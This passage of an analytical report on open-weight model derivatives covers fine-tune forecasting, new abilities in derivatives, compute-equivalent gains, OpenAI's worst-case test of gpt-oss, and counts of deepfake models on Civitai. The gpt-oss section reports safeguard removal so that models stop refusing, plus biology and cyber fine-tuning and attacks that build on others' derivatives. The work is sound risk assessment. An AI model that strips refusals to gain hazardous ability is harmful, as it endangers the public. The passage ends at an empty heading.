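| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 39 | 51 |
| 12 | 151 | 343 |
| 24 | 304 | 1,267 |
| Ceiling | 402 | 2,980 |

These two curves are indistinguishable in practice at month 3, even though one ceiling is more than seven times the other. Real counts also vary by chance. If uploads arrive independently, an expected count of 7 has a standard deviation of √7 ≈ 2.6, so a count of 5 or 10 would not be unusual. Even at month 6, the gap between 39 and 51 is less than two standard deviations. In practice the variation is larger, because one person may upload several derivatives at once.

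### Warning signs in the fit

Bhandari and colleagues fitted the formula to monthly counts of fine-tunes on Hugging Face. They identified the fine-tunes from tags and model names, and left out the oldest models, such as GPT-2, whose creation dates on the site are wrong.

The counts are very uneven. Of 4,121 base models, 52 (1.26%) accounted for 80% of all fine-tunes. On average, those 52 had about 310 times as many fine-tunes as the rest. A formula can therefore fit most base models well but be of little use for the few that account for most fine-tunes.

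The study concludes that the curve fits reasonably well for most models, but some of its estimates for λ are as high as 10⁷. Among the 50 models with the most fine-tunes, ten have a λ above 30,000. One is the small version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, with a λ of about 295,000 and a μ of about 91, which puts the midpoint some 10³⁹ months after release. A likely cause is that growth had not yet begun to flatten, so many combinations of an enormous ceiling and a distant midpoint fit the data almost equally well, and the fitting program can return an implausible one.

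The study states that the fit failed for another ten models. All ten have the same parameter values (λ = 0.5, μ = 2, σ = 0.5), which are probably the program's starting guesses. With these values, Llama 3.1 8B would have a ceiling of 0.65 fine-tunes.

Bhandari and colleagues blame irregular growth for these failures. But all ten models came out in July 2024 or later, so they had at most about seven months of data when the study was written in early 2025. The short history would explain the failures at least as well, and it is a bigger problem for forecasters, who mostly want to know about new models.

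The other thirty fits look more normal and may follow the past counts closely, but their ceilings are meaningless. The first version of Mistral 7B has a λ of 15.9, which implies about 8 million eventual fine-tunes. Qwen1.5-0.5B, with a λ of 21.2, would reach 1.7 billion, more than 500 times the number of public models on Hugging Face in July 2026.

Anyone reusing the published values should also check the units. The study measures t in months, but the Qwen1.5-0.5B values would then imply 6.4 million fine-tunes after one year. With t in years, they would imply about 41,000, which is at least possible.

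Some models are also slow to attract fine-tuning. Bhandari and colleagues found that IBM's models had little or no fine-tuning at first and attracted significant interest some months later. A curve fitted to the early months would not have predicted this increase.

### The DeepSeek-R1 forecast

Bhandari and colleagues applied the same formula to downloads and made a forecast that we can now score. From 20 days of data on DeepSeek-R1, they expected the model to reach 1.3 billion downloads by 5 April 2025, 75 days after its release.

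By 1 March 2025, all the leading language models that Lambert and Brand track had been downloaded a total of 339 million times since November 2023. The forecast implied that R1 alone would reach nearly four times that total five weeks later. R1 had 24.8 million downloads by 23 May 2026, sixteen months after its release, so the forecast was at least 52 times too high. All of DeepSeek's models together had only 128.2 million in January 2026. The filter Lambert and Brand applied to their older data could not account for a gap this large.

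Such errors are easy to make with this formula because λ is in an exponent. If we treat both download figures as ceilings, 24.8 million corresponds to a λ of about 17 and 1.3 billion to a λ of about 21. Overestimating λ by less than a quarter was enough to make the forecast 52 times too high. Twenty days of data from the steepest part of a launch can't determine λ that precisely.

The study presents the close match between the curves and the observed downloads as a sign that the approach works, but the curves were fitted to those same downloads. A rough calculation would have been a better check. To reach 1.3 billion on time, R1 needed at least 23 million downloads a day for 55 days, and its actual total for the next sixteen months was close to 23 million.

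### Extending the Qwen total

A much simpler method did better on Qwen derivatives. It takes the summer report's figures, as quoted by Constellation Research, and extends the daily rate in a straight line:

forecast = 151,448 + (days since the count) × (180 to 210)

The autumn report, which Hugging Face published on 30 November, put the total above 170,000. To score the forecast, we need to know when the company took each count. 华尔街见闻 refers to a July snapshot in the summer report, so 31 July is a reasonable starting point. The end date is less certain because, in 凤凰网's account of the autumn report, some figures cover the first ten months of the year and others run to 20 November.

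| Assumed date of the autumn count | Days since 31 July | Forecast | Daily rate needed to reach 170,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October | 92 | 168,000–170,800 | 202 |
| 20 November | 112 | 171,600–175,000 | 166 |
| 30 November | 122 | 173,400–177,100 | 152 |

The forecast agrees with the reported total on all three dates, though on the earliest only the top of the range does. If the summer count dated from 14 August, when Fortune says the report came out, and the autumn count from 31 October, the forecast would be 165,500 to 167,800, which is slightly too low. The reported total of "over 170,000" is too vague to show whether growth had sped up or slowed down since the summer. The forecast holds only under Hugging Face's counting rule.

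An outdated starting count can cause a larger forecasting error than a slightly wrong growth rate. Hugging Face published a count of 113,000 on 17 March 2026, but that figure was probably over two months old. Someone who treated it as current and added 180 to 210 a day would have predicted 137,500 to 141,600 by 31 July, which is 7% to 9% too low.

Running totals also make forecasts look better than they are, because most of the total already exists when the forecaster starts. Predicting no new Qwen derivatives after July would have put the total only about 11% below 170,000. Scoring the number of derivatives added after the forecast is more informative, because a prediction of none is then 100% too low.

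### Why family totals are easier to forecast

The Qwen total combines base models of different ages, so interest in some is rising while interest in others fades. When a developer moves from one Qwen model to the next, the first model's growth slows and the second's increases, but the family total grows as before. A single model's count includes no newer model to offset the slowdown when interest fades.

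Adding models together also cancels out some of the random error. Suppose a forecaster is typically wrong by 80% about how many derivatives each model will gain next month, and the errors are independent. If n models contribute equally, the typical error for the total is

80% / √n

The models in a real family do not contribute equally, so n should be the effective number of models, 1 / Σsᵢ², where sᵢ is each model's share of the new derivatives. If ten models have 8% each and a hundred others split the remaining 20% equally, the sum of squares is 10 × 0.08² + 100 × 0.002² = 0.0644. The family is then equivalent to about 15.5 equal models, and the typical error falls from 80% to about 20%.

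A model's relative adoption can rise and fall within months. On Lambert and Brand's Relative Adoption Metric, GLM-5 rose from 6.8 after two weeks to 20.2 after a month, then fell to 7.4 after three months. A forecaster who extended the first month's trend would have predicted far too high a score. These scores are for downloads, though, and derivative counts may be steadier.

Averaging doesn't help with changes that affect the whole family at once. In September 2026, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face, according to 凤凰网. If agents or spammers start publishing fine-tunes in large numbers, Qwen's daily rate could rise without any more people building on it.

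A family can also lose ground when its developer releases little that people want to fine-tune, as happened with Llama. A straight line is therefore reasonable for Qwen over a few months, but a two-year forecast depends on what Alibaba releases.

### Testing a curve on held-out months

A held-out test checks a forecasting method against data that wasn't used to fit the curve. To test a method for predicting month 12 from month 3, a forecaster fits the curve to the first three months of an older release and compares the forecast with the actual count at month 12. Repeating this for many releases shows how large the errors usually are.

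Absolute errors would let the most popular models dominate the result. A better score for a forecast f and an actual count a is

error = |ln((f + 1)/(a + 1))|

Scoring forecasts on the logarithm of the derivative count plus 1 treats forecasts of double and half the actual count as about equally wrong. Adding 1 keeps the score defined for the many models with no derivatives.

Suppose a release follows the steeper curve in the table above and has 343 fine-tunes at month 12. A forecaster who chose the other curve at month 3 would have predicted 151, an error of 0.82. A straight line based on the growth between months 2 and 3 would give about 47, an error of 1.97. The straight-line method worked for the Qwen total but does much worse here because the new model's growth has barely started by month 3. The R1 forecast had an error of at least 3.96.

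Every curve should have to outperform simple baselines like that straight line. Another good baseline uses the growth of past releases. If older models typically had 20 times as many derivatives at month 12 as at month 3, a new model with 7 at month 3 would get a forecast of 140 at month 12. If the middle 80% of those ratios ran from 5 to 60, the forecast range would be 35 to 420. (These ratios are invented, but anyone can calculate real ones from creation dates.) Forecasters could also use past releases in the citation formula by limiting λ to values that older models have reached. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the outliers may need extra constraints.

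The forecaster should choose test cases by what was visible on release day, as with any reference class. Testing only on the 50 most fine-tuned models would exclude releases that looked promising at month 3 and then stopped attracting derivatives. The data should also come from a snapshot saved at month 3, not a list downloaded later.

The test releases should be newer than those used to calculate the ratios or limits, as they will be in a real forecast. Ranges need testing as well as single figures. If a method gives 80% ranges, about eight in ten held-out counts should fall inside them. If only five in ten do, the ranges are too narrow. The test period should also include some sudden jumps, such as those after a new tool, because any smooth curve will look good without them.

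## Capabilities that first appeared in derivatives

Derivative counts measure how much people built on a release, but not whether the derivatives could do anything the base model couldn't. Some derivatives did add a capability. Stable Diffusion makes still pictures, but within a year of its release people were using it to make short animations. In other well-known cases, the base model already had the capability, or the derivative only made it cheaper to use.

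### A test for new abilities

An ability first appeared in a derivative if it meets three conditions:

- The base model could not do the task at release.
- A derivative later could.
- No better prompt would have got the base model to do it.

The last condition is the hardest to check, because nobody can try every prompt. A long, unsuccessful search makes it likely that the ability is new, but someone may still find a prompt that works. If the base model can do the task with the right prompt, the ability was latent, and the derivative only made it easier to reach.

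Repeated attempts help to tell the two apart. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each try will usually fail a test that allows one try, but it has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 50 tries. A derivative that solves it on the first try is more reliable, which may matter a great deal to users, but the base model could already find the answer.

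A fair comparison also gives both models the same tools and the same way of generating answers. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) tested small models altered to run some of their layers more than once. One fix, which makes a model finish its answer before it reaches the length limit, raised the unaltered model's score from 44% to 54%, above the altered model's 48% without the fix. When both models had the fix, the altered one scored 57.3% and the unaltered one 54.8%. Applying the fix only to the altered model would have made the repeated layers seem responsible for a gain that came mostly from finishing answers.

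### Image models

Stable Diffusion can draw a dog, but no written prompt describes one particular dog precisely enough to produce the same animal every time. Google researchers published DreamBooth, a method for doing this, in August 2022 and demonstrated it on a closed model. It trains an image model further on three to five pictures of the subject, labelled with a rare word, and on the model's own pictures of ordinary dogs, so that other dogs don't start to look like the new one. Hobbyists had adapted it to Stable Diffusion by September. This ability passes the test because the subject's appearance was new information, although the ability to draw the dog in another place or pose came from the base model.

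Textual inversion, also from August 2022, changes no weights. It searches for a list of numbers (768 of them in Stable Diffusion 1) that makes the model reproduce the subject when the list replaces a word in the prompt. Nobody could type such a word, but the original model can draw the subject from it, so the ability to draw many unfamiliar subjects was already latent. DreamBooth usually gave a closer likeness, which suggests that the original weights lacked some of the detail.

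In December 2022 the programmer Simo Ryu applied LoRA to Stable Diffusion, which reduced the file for a trained subject from a few gigabytes to a few megabytes. This added no new ability, but it probably increased the number of derivatives more than DreamBooth itself did, given how many of Civitai's models are adapters.

ControlNet followed in February 2023, less than six months after the base model. It lets a user supply an outline, a depth map or a stick figure, and the picture follows it. The method copies part of the network, trains the copy on pictures paired with their outlines or poses, and adds its output to that of the original. If F is a block of the network with frozen weights Θ, x is its usual input and c is the outline, the new output is

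y = F(x; Θ) + Z₂(F(x + Z₁(c); Θ′))

Θ′ stands for the copy's weights, and Z₁ and Z₂ are small layers that start at zero. The added term is therefore zero when training begins, and the model produces the same images as before, so training can't wreck the base model's existing abilities. People could already guide the layout a little by starting from a rough sketch instead of pure noise. Precise control over details such as the angle of an elbow was new, because a text prompt can't specify them and the base model had no input for a stick figure.

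Derivatives of Stable Diffusion could generate motion about eleven months after its release. The base model draws each picture separately, so a series of frames flickers and the figure changes from one to the next. AnimateDiff, published in July 2023, adds a module that relates the frames to one another, trained on millions of video clips while the base weights stayed fixed. People could then plug the module into existing fine-tunes of the same base, including anime models whose makers had never worked with video. Motion is the clearest new ability of the group because the base model had learned only from still pictures.

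Methods that needed more took longer to appear. DreamBooth needed only a few personal pictures and arrived within weeks, while the methods that needed new network parts and large training datasets took five to eleven months. Four cases from the early days of image models are a weak basis for a rule, and the same work would probably go faster with today's tools.

### Language models

Training LLaMA to follow instructions, as was done to make Alpaca and Vicuna, probably changed how it responded more than what it knew. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin and colleagues found that base models such as Mistral 7B already had much of the ability to follow instructions. With three worked examples and a general instruction placed before each question, these models did about as well as versions fine-tuned to follow instructions.

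Longer context is a less obvious case. LLaMA could handle 2,048 tokens, and beyond that its output became incoherent. The limit came from how it encodes word order. It rotates pairs of numbers in each token's representation by angles mθⱼ, where m is the token's position and θⱼ is the speed of pair j. Positions past 2,048 produced angles that had not occurred in training.

In June 2023 a hobbyist known as kaiokendev replaced m with m/s. With s = 4, a text of 8,192 tokens fits into the familiar range in steps of a quarter, and a little fine-tuning gets the model used to the closer spacing. Researchers at Meta published the same idea within days. Another hobbyist, bloc97, then posted a variant on Reddit that worked without any training. The speeds are θⱼ = b^(−2j/d), where b is 10,000 and d is 128 in LLaMA, and the variant changes b to

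b′ = b × s^(d/(d − 2))

For s = 4, b′ is about 40,900. The fastest rotation, which helps the model tell neighbouring words apart, stays the same, and the slowest becomes four times slower. The same hobbyist and three colleagues refined the method in YaRN, published at the end of August. YaRN leaves the fast rotations unchanged, slows the slowest by the full factor and applies a mix of the two to those in between. With some further training, it extended Llama 2's context from 4,096 tokens to about 128,000.

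No prompt could have made LLaMA handle 8,000 tokens, so longer context meets all three conditions as worded. But changing one number in the software gave the model much of this ability without changing its weights, so it is more accurate to call the ability latent. A test at release that varied only the prompts would have missed it.

LLaVA gave the LLaMA family image input in April 2023, 52 days after Meta announced LLaMA. Its developers took picture features from CLIP, an existing model that links images to text, and trained a single matrix to convert them into the form that Vicuna, a LLaMA derivative, uses for words. They then trained the matrix and Vicuna together on 158,000 questions and answers about pictures. GPT-4 had written these from captions and object positions without seeing the pictures. The ability was new to the family because LLaMA could not take in images, although CLIP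 could already process images and Vicuna could already generate text.

Within 14 days of LLaMA's announcement, llama.cpp made it possible to run the model on a laptop, which reduced the hardware needed but added no new capability. Lower hardware requirements can still lead to new capabilities indirectly. In May 2023, Dettmers and colleagues published QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a compressed base model. It cut the memory needed to fine-tune the largest LLaMA model from over 780 gigabytes to under 48, which let far more people try to teach the model new abilities.

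Step-by-step reasoning in small models is the hardest case to classify. DeepSeek compared two ways of teaching it to the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, about four months after that model's release. The model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, after trial-and-error training, and 72.6% after learning to imitate R1's solutions (distillation). In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem. With enough attempts, base models solved at least as many problems as versions trained by trial and error, but distilled models solved some that their bases did not. This suggests that trial and error mostly drew out ability the base models already had, while distillation added new ability.

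### Whether merges exceed their parents

A merge can produce new abilities even though it adds no training data. The best example comes from the Japanese company Sakana AI. In March 2024 its researchers combined three fine-tunes of Mistral 7B, one good at Japanese and two good at mathematics. They used an evolutionary search, which tries many mixtures and repeatedly varies the best ones. On 250 mathematics problems in Japanese, the parents scored between about 10% and 30%, and the merge scored about 52%.

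Chance can't explain a lead of 22 points, since the standard error of each score is about 3 points. Selection is also less of a worry than it was on the Open LLM Leaderboard, because the search used a different set of problems. But an answer counted as correct only if the reasoning was in Japanese. The mathematics models may have been able to solve some problems that were marked wrong because of the language, and a better prompt might have recovered some of them. The merged model clearly beat its parents at the combined task, though each part of the skill was already in one of them.

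A model's popularity is weak evidence of whether a capability first appeared in a derivative. Horwitz and colleagues found that merged language models had 30% more influence than their unmerged siblings, but they measured influence by the downloads of a model's descendants. People also tend to merge models that are already popular.

Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, tried to predict a model's test scores from those of its relatives. Their simplest method averages the results of a model's parents and children. A more elaborate one gives each model u a list of numbers m_u and each question i a list x_i, and predicts the chance of a correct answer from how well the two lists match. It then adds a penalty for every pair of related models whose lists differ:

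½ Σ A_uv ‖m_u − m_v‖²

A_uv is 1 if model u or model v derives directly from the other, and 0 otherwise. The penalty pulls related models closer together, but a model's own results can still move it away from them.

Within the Qwen2.5-7B family, the elaborate method's predictions had a correlation of 0.719 with the actual scores, and those from simple averaging had a correlation of 0.367. The test group had only 18 models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.38 to 0.89 for the elaborate method, and from slightly below zero to 0.71 for simple averaging.

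The results by subject were only partly consistent between the smaller and larger experiments. In the smaller one, simple averaging did poorly on instruction following (0.175) but better on graduate-level science questions (0.433) and multi-step reasoning puzzles (0.612). Tamura and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and merging change instruction following a great deal, while specialised knowledge and complex reasoning stay closer to those of the parent models. That would fit the history of Alpaca. In the larger experiment, however, with 200 test models of all kinds, averaging scored about the same on instruction following (0.373) and the puzzles (0.379), and only the science questions stood out (0.480).

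Neither experiment shows how often an ordinary model has an exceptional derivative. A correlation measures whether the predictions rank models correctly, so predictions that are too low for every model can still score well. Simple averaging can't predict a derivative that beats all the models being averaged, because an average never exceeds the highest score in it. Lineage is a reasonable guide to how an ordinary derivative will perform, but a poor guide to how well the best descendant in a family will do.

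### Derivatives that outperformed their bases in 2026

Cursor's unpublished model Composer 2 is one of the clearest recent examples of a derivative that beat its base, Kimi K2.5. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor trained the base on a large amount of code and then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Composer 2 was ready in March, about two months after Kimi K2.5 came out.

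| Test | Kimi K2.5, run by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by its developer | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | None | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

The size of the gain depends on the harness, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions. Cursor trained Composer 2 in its own harness, which Kimi K2.5 had not been trained to use. If we instead use the scores reported by Kimi K2.5's developer, the gain on SWE-bench Multilingual shrinks from 8.6 points to 0.7, but the gain on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, is still 10.9 points. Nobody outside Cursor can repeat the CursorBench comparison, because that benchmark consists of the company's own engineering work.

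Cursor also tracked the best result out of several attempts, which rose along with the average during trial-and-error training. This goes against the pattern Yue and colleagues found and suggests that the training expanded the range of problems the model could solve. But the curves start after the extra training on code, so they don't compare Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5.

Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes a legal model that the software company made by training a LoRA adapter for Kimi K3 on about 1,750 legal tasks. Fireworks, which trained the model with Harvey, reports that it scored 19.7% on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, compared with 10.8% for the base model. A model passes a task only if its work meets every criterion, and tasks have 50 criteria on average. But on its Kimi website, Moonshot AI cites an outside evaluation in which the unmodified Kimi K3 passed 26.7% of tasks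 with a different grader and a different, minimal harness. Scores depend on the harness and grader as well as the model, so this result doesn't show that the base model is better than Tenet.

On another legal test, APEX Agents, Tenet scored 74.0% and Kimi K3's published score was 58.8%. Harvey found that running Kimi K3 in its own harness raised the model's score to 67.5%. The harness therefore accounts for 8.7 points of the 15.2-point gap, and training for at most 6.5. On a contract-negotiation test run in a third party's standard harness, Tenet gained a similar 6.2 points over Kimi K3.

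Tenet's delay is also uncertain. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Harvey announced Tenet on 20 August, about three and a half weeks after that date, but describes two months of training. Either the training began with early access, as NovelAI's had, or the two months include work on other models or work done after the announcement.

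Harvey's results for a different base, GLM-5.2, better separate the effect of the harness from the effect of training. With a harness that let it hand parts of a large document search to copies of itself, the model met 46.1% of the criteria. Training within that harness raised the figure to 60.1%, mostly because the model learned to delegate more.

A published example is DaisyRose-27B, which the start-up RadixArk made from Qwen3.8-27B and released in November, three months after its base. *DaisyRose-27B* (2026) reports that the model scored 12.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, compared with 5.6% for the base. On six other tests it gained between 0.4 and 4 points.

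The training method makes it likely that much of this capability was latent in the base model. RadixArk adjusted each of its 1,200 training tasks until the base solved it some of the time. Trial-and-error training generally depends on such successes, because if every attempt fails, every attempt gets the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from. The base scored 5.6% with one try per task, but it could score much higher with several. If it had the same 5.6% chance on every task, three tries would solve 15.9% of them, more than DaisyRose solved with one. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower, and RadixArk doesn't report it.

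A stronger candidate for a new ability comes from Together AI's *Distilling Kimi-K3.1-Pro into Qwen3.8-27B*. When asked to translate into Lao, Qwen3.8-27B answered in Thai, a related language. After training on a larger model's translations, it reached 93% of that model's score in Lao and kept its ability in Thai. A prompt full of Lao examples might have elicited some of the Lao ability from the base model, but a model that answers in the wrong language was probably trained on too little of the right one.

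The table below gives a verdict on each main case, with delays counted from the base model's release or announcement.

| Capability | Base model | Delay | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing a particular subject | Stable Diffusion | Weeks | Partly new, partly latent |
| Control by pose or outline | Stable Diffusion | Under 6 months | New |
| Motion | Stable Diffusion | 11 months | New |
| Running on a laptop | LLaMA | 14 days | Lower cost |
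| Following instructions | LLaMA | 17 days | Mostly latent |
| Image input | LLaMA | 52 days | New |
| Longer context | LLaMA | 4 months | Mostly latent |
| Mathematics in Japanese | Mistral 7B | 6 months | New combination of existing skills |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Qwen2.5 | 4 months | Partly new, partly latent |
| Long coding tasks | Kimi K2.5 | 2 months | Probably partly new |
| Long command-line tasks | Qwen3.8-27B | 3 months | Probably mostly latent |
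| Lao | Qwen3.8-27B | Within 4 months | Probably new |

### Measuring gains in training compute

Gains on different tests are hard to compare, because ten points on a mathematics test may take far more effort than ten on a quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert them into a common unit. Suppose a model trained with computing power C improves after some later change, and matching that improvement by ordinary training alone would have taken C′. The compute-equivalent gain is then

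CEG = C′ / C

Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It scored higher than GPT-3 on several tests, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. Learning to use tools therefore improved its scores on those tests more than increasing its training compute about 20 times would have. This is a lower limit, because an even larger model might also have scored lower than Toolformer.

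Most of the changes in the study improved performance as much as using more than 5 times the training compute would, and many as much as using more than 20 times. Fine-tuning for them usually took less than 1% of the compute used for the original training. Some of these gains don't need a derivative. On one set of tests, putting a few solved examples in the prompt helped as much as using more than 26 times the training compute. This required no extra training, so anyone could have gotten that gain from the base model.

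The measure also doesn't show whether an ability is new. The largest gain in the study, more than 3,900-fold, was in instruction following by InstructGPT, an OpenAI model fine-tuned for that purpose. That ability was already largely latent, and InstructGPT gained nothing on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers and have little confidence in any single estimate. They also warn that a gain of 5 on one test doesn't make a model as useful overall as five times the training would.

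Later estimates are in a similar range. The research group Epoch AI compared models before and after reasoning training and estimated a gain of about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that such improvements make models about three times more efficient each year. At that pace, applying two years of new methods to a released model would have the same effect as multiplying its training compute by nine, if all the methods worked on that model.

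There are two reasons not to apply such a multiplier to the next open release. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a study of methods for the original training, found that the gain from a method can depend on how much compute the model uses, so a figure from a small model may be wrong for a large one. Developers have also begun to do much more of this work before release. Epoch AI notes that most language models once used about 100 times more compute for their original training than for everything after it, and that this began to change around September 2024. The 1% cost figure from 2023 is out of date for work on that scale, and a model released with extensive reasoning training probably leaves outsiders less to add. On the other hand, methods are improving faster. Another Epoch AI analysis found that reasoning models improved two to three times faster than other models.

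### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI estimated how dangerous a derivative of it could become. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made private versions of the 120-billion-parameter model that no longer refused harmful requests. They then trained these further in biology and in cybersecurity, using OpenAI's own methods. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

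Extra training raised the model's biology scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. It still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, and led by a point on that one. The two were about level on a set of outside tests. In cybersecurity the extra training made almost no difference. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's safety advisers concluded the modified model did not reach the level the company calls "High" in either field, and that this result contributed to the decision to release.

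The evaluation group METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight as implemented and one, to set clear criteria for "High", as partly addressed. OpenAI said it had set thresholds in advance but did not share them, so outsiders can't check how close the model came to them. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI approved METR's account before publication.

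Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why gpt-oss could be more capable than they measured. Their training sets were small, their harnesses were simple, and they did not try restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. But they compared their modified model with other developers' open models that nobody had modified in the same way, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

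An attacker could build on someone else's derivative, a case that OpenAI's study excludes by assuming the attacker starts from the original release. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and publishes the result. A malicious user could then start from that model and pay only for the last step.

No published result seems to contradict the finding for gpt-oss itself, but this is limited reassurance because few people who did better at the same task would publish their results. In the conference version of the study, Wallace et al. (2026) reworded the conclusion to say that the results had led them to believe the release would add only limited new harm.

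The 2026 derivatives give a reason to doubt that the cybersecurity result would hold for a newer base model. Wallace and colleagues traced most of the cybersecurity failures to general weaknesses in long tasks, such as managing time badly, mishandling tools and giving up too soon. Composer 2 and DaisyRose improved most on long tasks. RadixArk's final training run took 63,000 processor-hours, or roughly $190,000 at an assumed $3 an hour, which is well within the budget of the attacker OpenAI imagined. This evidence is indirect, because both derivatives have different bases from gpt-oss and neither company trained for attacks.

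There is still no agreed way to test what a model could do after modification. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* nevertheless treats fine-tuning tests as necessary before release, because ordinary tests give only a lower bound on what a modified model could do. It also recommends that developers consider merging, distillation and other changes, whereas OpenAI's study mainly tried one kind of training.

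### How much a release test misses

A model's score at release is a fairly good guide to how its derivatives will do on exams. DaisyRose gained 1.5 points on graduate-level science questions and 0.4 on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of knowledge across many subjects. Tenet scored about the same as its base model on tests of legal knowledge.

Scores on long tasks are much less stable. Where the base model passed only 5% to 11% of these tasks, a specialised derivative passed about twice as many within three months. Part of that gain came from better harnesses, but a forecast of what people will be able to do with a model should include that part too.

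A model's score at release can be useless for predicting what its derivatives will do if the model refuses the request or lacks something that others could add. The released gpt-oss scored zero on one of OpenAI's biology tests because it refused to answer, while the modified version scored above human experts. No test of Stable Diffusion in August 2022 could have measured how well it animates. The gap between the release score and later capability has no typical size in these cases, so a forecaster has to ask separately what the model refuses to do and what someone could attach to it.

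These figures come from companies and researchers who had a success to report. Most derivatives are copies or small adaptations and show no such gains, so a doubling on long tasks describes only the best descendants of a strong base model. Those are the derivatives that matter for a risk assessment. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, in which protective measures start below the level of ability that would be dangerous. A buffer that allows for doubled scores on long tasks would have covered Tenet but not DaisyRose, which slightly exceeded a doubling in three months.

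## Sexual and non-consensual imagery from modified image models

The methods used to train Stable Diffusion to draw a particular dog work just as well for a particular person. The result is a deepfake model, which makes realistic pictures of an identifiable person, usually without their consent. Researchers have counted these models, mostly on Civitai, and identified the people they depict. Nobody knows how many sexual images people have made with them, because most are made on private computers.

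### Adapters of real people

For *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt collected every model on Civitai tagged "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads in total, and 80% were LoRA adapters. The first appeared in November 2022, the month the site opened and three months after Stable Diffusion's release. People uploaded almost 2,400 of the models in December 2024 alone.

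Wagner and Cetinic reached nearly the same total by a different method in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*. They used Civitai's marker for models of real people and found 33,804 adapters, about 15% of all adapters on the site in January 2025. After excluding unclear cases, they identified 16,078 different people.

"Celebrity" is a loose label. More than 1,000 of the models had tags that linked the person to Instagram, and at least one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 followers there. A small group made most of the models. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded any. One of them had uploaded 975, and about half had uploaded just one.

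Hawkins and his co-authors labelled 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux derivatives by hand, leaving out those with few downloads, to see which base models people used. They found 2,081 that depicted real people, and 96% of these depicted women.

| Base model and site | Derivatives examined | Depicting real people | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, Civitai | 7,119 | 799 | 11% |
| Flux, Civitai | 3,072 | 1,085 | 35% |
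| Stable Diffusion, Hugging Face | 3,872 | 11 | 0.3% |
| Flux, Hugging Face | 1,286 | 186 | 14.5% |

Flux had been out for about five months, yet it had more deepfake models in the sample than Stable Diffusion had gained in over two years. Uploads of "Celebrity" models of all kinds also jumped in August 2024, when Flux was released. A switch from one base model to the other would not have raised the total, so Flux probably added to the number of deepfake models. The most likely reason is that its pictures were more realistic, but training tools were improving at the same time, and one release is not enough evidence to separate the two effects.

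The number of these adapters made for sexual images is harder to determine. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and fewer than 0.4% had the tags "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). Civitai's rules already forbade sexual pictures of real people, so makers had a reason to leave such tags off. Some descriptions still suggested sexual use, and 14 of the hundred most downloaded models depicted adult performers. The tags therefore give only a minimum, and the true share could be far higher.

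### What Civitai's users asked for

Requests are a more direct sign of what people want. In October 2023 Civitai began letting users offer small payments, called bounties, for models or pictures they wanted. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) analysed 4,847 of these requests, posted up to January 2025. About 62% asked for a LoRA adapter, which the buyer could use any number of times. Sexual or other adult content made up 48% of all requests, and more than half of each week's requests from September 2024. Requests for adult content paid six dollars on average.

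Of the requests, 323 (6.7%) were for a real person, and 289 of those were for women. Only 24 of the 323 were openly sexual, but requests include only what buyers were willing to write in public. Someone who asks for an adapter with an innocent description can still make sexual pictures with it later.

Civitai banned requests for real people in the second half of August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues found that the requests continued and that some were still on the site when they wrote their paper. The ban came in the same month as the jump in deepfake models. It can't have caused much of that jump, because the site had only a few hundred requests for real people over the whole period, compared with thousands of new models a month by the end of 2024.

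Wagner and Cetinic examined the ratings of more than 40 million images posted on Civitai and found that the share rated above the mildest level rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. The 80% includes images with only revealing clothes or light gore, so the pornographic share is smaller. Most of these images may not show real people, since anime and game characters were among the most common subjects on the site, and sexual images of fictional adults don't violate anyone's consent.

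### Child abuse imagery

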